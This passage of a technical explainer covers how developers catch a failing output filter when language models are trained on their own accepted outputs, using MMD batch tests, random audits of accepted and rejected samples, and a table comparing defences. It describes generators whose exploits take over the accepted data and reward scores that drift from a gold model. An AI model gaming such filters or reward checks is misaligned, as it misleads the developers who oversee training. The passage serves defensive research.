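SmolLM2 became repetitive, which a repetition filter might catch. GPT-2 became incoherent, and its variety score rose above the 88.8 measured for human text, so the same filter would have accepted its output more readily than human text. MAUVE scores fell sharply for both models.

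*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is a simpler way to compare two batches. To compare accepted outputs with held-out human texts:

1. Turn each text into a number or a list of numbers, such as its length or a language model's representation of its meaning.
2. Define the similarity of two texts as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them in suitable units. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and distant ones a similarity near 0.
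3. Calculate the average similarity between pairs of human texts, between pairs of accepted texts, and between human and accepted texts.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

The result is the squared MMD, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Suppose half of the human answers are short (−1 on some scale) and half are long (+1), while every accepted answer is of medium length (0). Both batches have the same average length. The average similarity is 0.57 among human answers, 1 among accepted answers and 0.61 between the two groups. The squared MMD is therefore 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, so the test detects a narrowing that a comparison of averages would miss.

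Small samples never match exactly, so developers need to know how large a difference chance can produce. They can mix the two batches, split the mixture at random a thousand times and calculate the MMD for each split. If the MMD of the original batches is larger than 95% of the values from the random splits, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 texts in each batch, one MMD takes about eight million similarity calculations, which requires little computing power.

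Wolf and colleagues used MMD differently, to compare the distribution of a reward model's scores with that of the gold model's scores after putting both on the same scale. The MMD fell early in training and then rose again as the generator moved far from its starting point, especially in the first round. It picked up differences among the highest scores that didn't show up in the averages. But matching distributions don't prove that two reward models agree. If one reverses the other's ranking and the scores are symmetric around zero, the MMD is zero even though the models disagree on every comparison.

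Batch tests also raise false alarms. Singh and colleagues found that a model's own correct solutions were better training data than human ones, so a difference from human writing isn't always bad. In mathematics, it makes more sense to compare the mix of topics, skills and difficulty levels than the wording. Batch tests can also miss fluent falsehoods if the numerical representation captures style and topic but not truth. And if developers start selecting data to improve the test result, the test becomes another filter and may lose its value as a warning.

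### Auditing the filter every round

Developers can detect a failed filter most directly by measuring its errors again. Before training on a new batch, they can draw random samples from both the accepted and rejected outputs and have a trusted source label them without seeing the filter's decisions. That source could be an expert, a slow and thorough checker, or a set of true answers kept out of training.

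Both samples are necessary. Let A be the share of outputs that the filter accepts, u the share of bad outputs in the accepted sample, and v the share of good outputs in the rejected sample. The true-accept and false-accept rates are then

φ = A(1 − u) / (A(1 − u) + (1 − A)v)

ψ = Au / (Au + (1 − A)(1 − v))

Suppose the filter accepts 42% of outputs, and an audit finds 43 bad outputs among 300 accepted ones and 21 good outputs among 300 rejected ones. Then the filter accepts about 90% of good outputs (φ ≈ 0.9) and 10% of bad ones (ψ ≈ 0.1). If ψ later rises to 0.7 while the generator stays the same, the audit would find about 160 bad outputs among 300 accepted ones. The acceptance rate would also rise, from 42% to 78%, but a better generator could cause the same rise, so you need the audit to tell which happened.

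An audit with no bad outputs still leaves some uncertainty. If the true bad share is s, the chance of finding none in 300 random samples is (1 − s)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the bad share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Two bad outputs in 300 raise the limit to about 2.1%. To establish a bad share below 0.1%, developers need roughly 3,000 samples with no bad outputs. In the experiments of Pipis and colleagues, one bad example in a thousand was enough to change a small model, and a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such an example.

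The risk of false reassurance also accumulates over repeated audits. A 5% risk per round can add up to a 40% risk of at least one false reassurance over ten rounds. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per round requires about 530 clean samples in each round to support the same 1% limit.

Developers should choose the stopping rule in advance. For example, they could stop when ψ rises by more than sampling error can explain or when bad outputs exceed a set share of the accepted data. The second condition matters because bad outputs can become more common while φ and ψ stay the same. After a failed audit, the safest response is to discard the batch, return to the last generator that passed, and repair the filter before continuing. In the example where exploits took over in five rounds, they made up 4.3% of the accepted data in the first round, so an audit of 300 accepted outputs would probably have found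 about 13.

No experiment described here tested this full procedure, but parts of it have support. Shafayat and colleagues used true answers to 1% of their problems to stop training before a self-agreement reward collapsed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, rejection rates, disagreement between verifiers, and outputs with unusually high scores but little independent support. Checking suspicious outputs can help find new exploits, but unbiased estimates of φ and ψ require random samples.

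At a dollar per label, auditing 600 outputs would cost $600 a round, but expert checks of long proofs would cost far more. An audit can miss very rare errors, and it will miss any error that the trusted source doesn't recognize. It also can't detect narrowing when every sampled output is good, so it works best with a batch test.

### Designs and causes of failure

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments, mostly with small models, and R marks entries based on reasoning.

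| Design | Bad outputs become more common | Error rates change with the generator | Missed errors multiply | The whole set narrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh labels | Helps if ψ falls (R) | Helps (E) | Helps if the labels cover the error (R) | Little effect (R) |
| Combining reward models | Little effect (R) | Helps with larger reward models (E) | Fails on shared errors (R) | Little effect (R) |
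| Restarting the generator | Helps (E) | Helps (E) | Helps unless the saved data contain the error (R) | Helps (E) |
| Training the filter alongside | Helps if ψ falls (R) | Helps (E) | Fails if the labels share the error (R) | Little effect (R) |
| Keeping human data | Dilutes them (R) | Doesn't correct the filter (E) | Slows the growth (R) | Helps (E) |
| Outside answers to failed problems | Helps with an exact check (E) | No effect (R) | No effect (R) | Helps (E) |
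| Resampling with a detector | Removes machine text, not errors (R) | Detector is less accurate on unfamiliar text (E) | May favor text that fools it (R) | Helps (E) |
| Whole-batch tests | Detect some cases (R) | Detect some cases (E) | Detect visible changes only (R) | Detect it (E) |
| Audits every round | Detect it (R) | Detect it (E) | Detect all but very rare errors (R) | Can miss it (R) |
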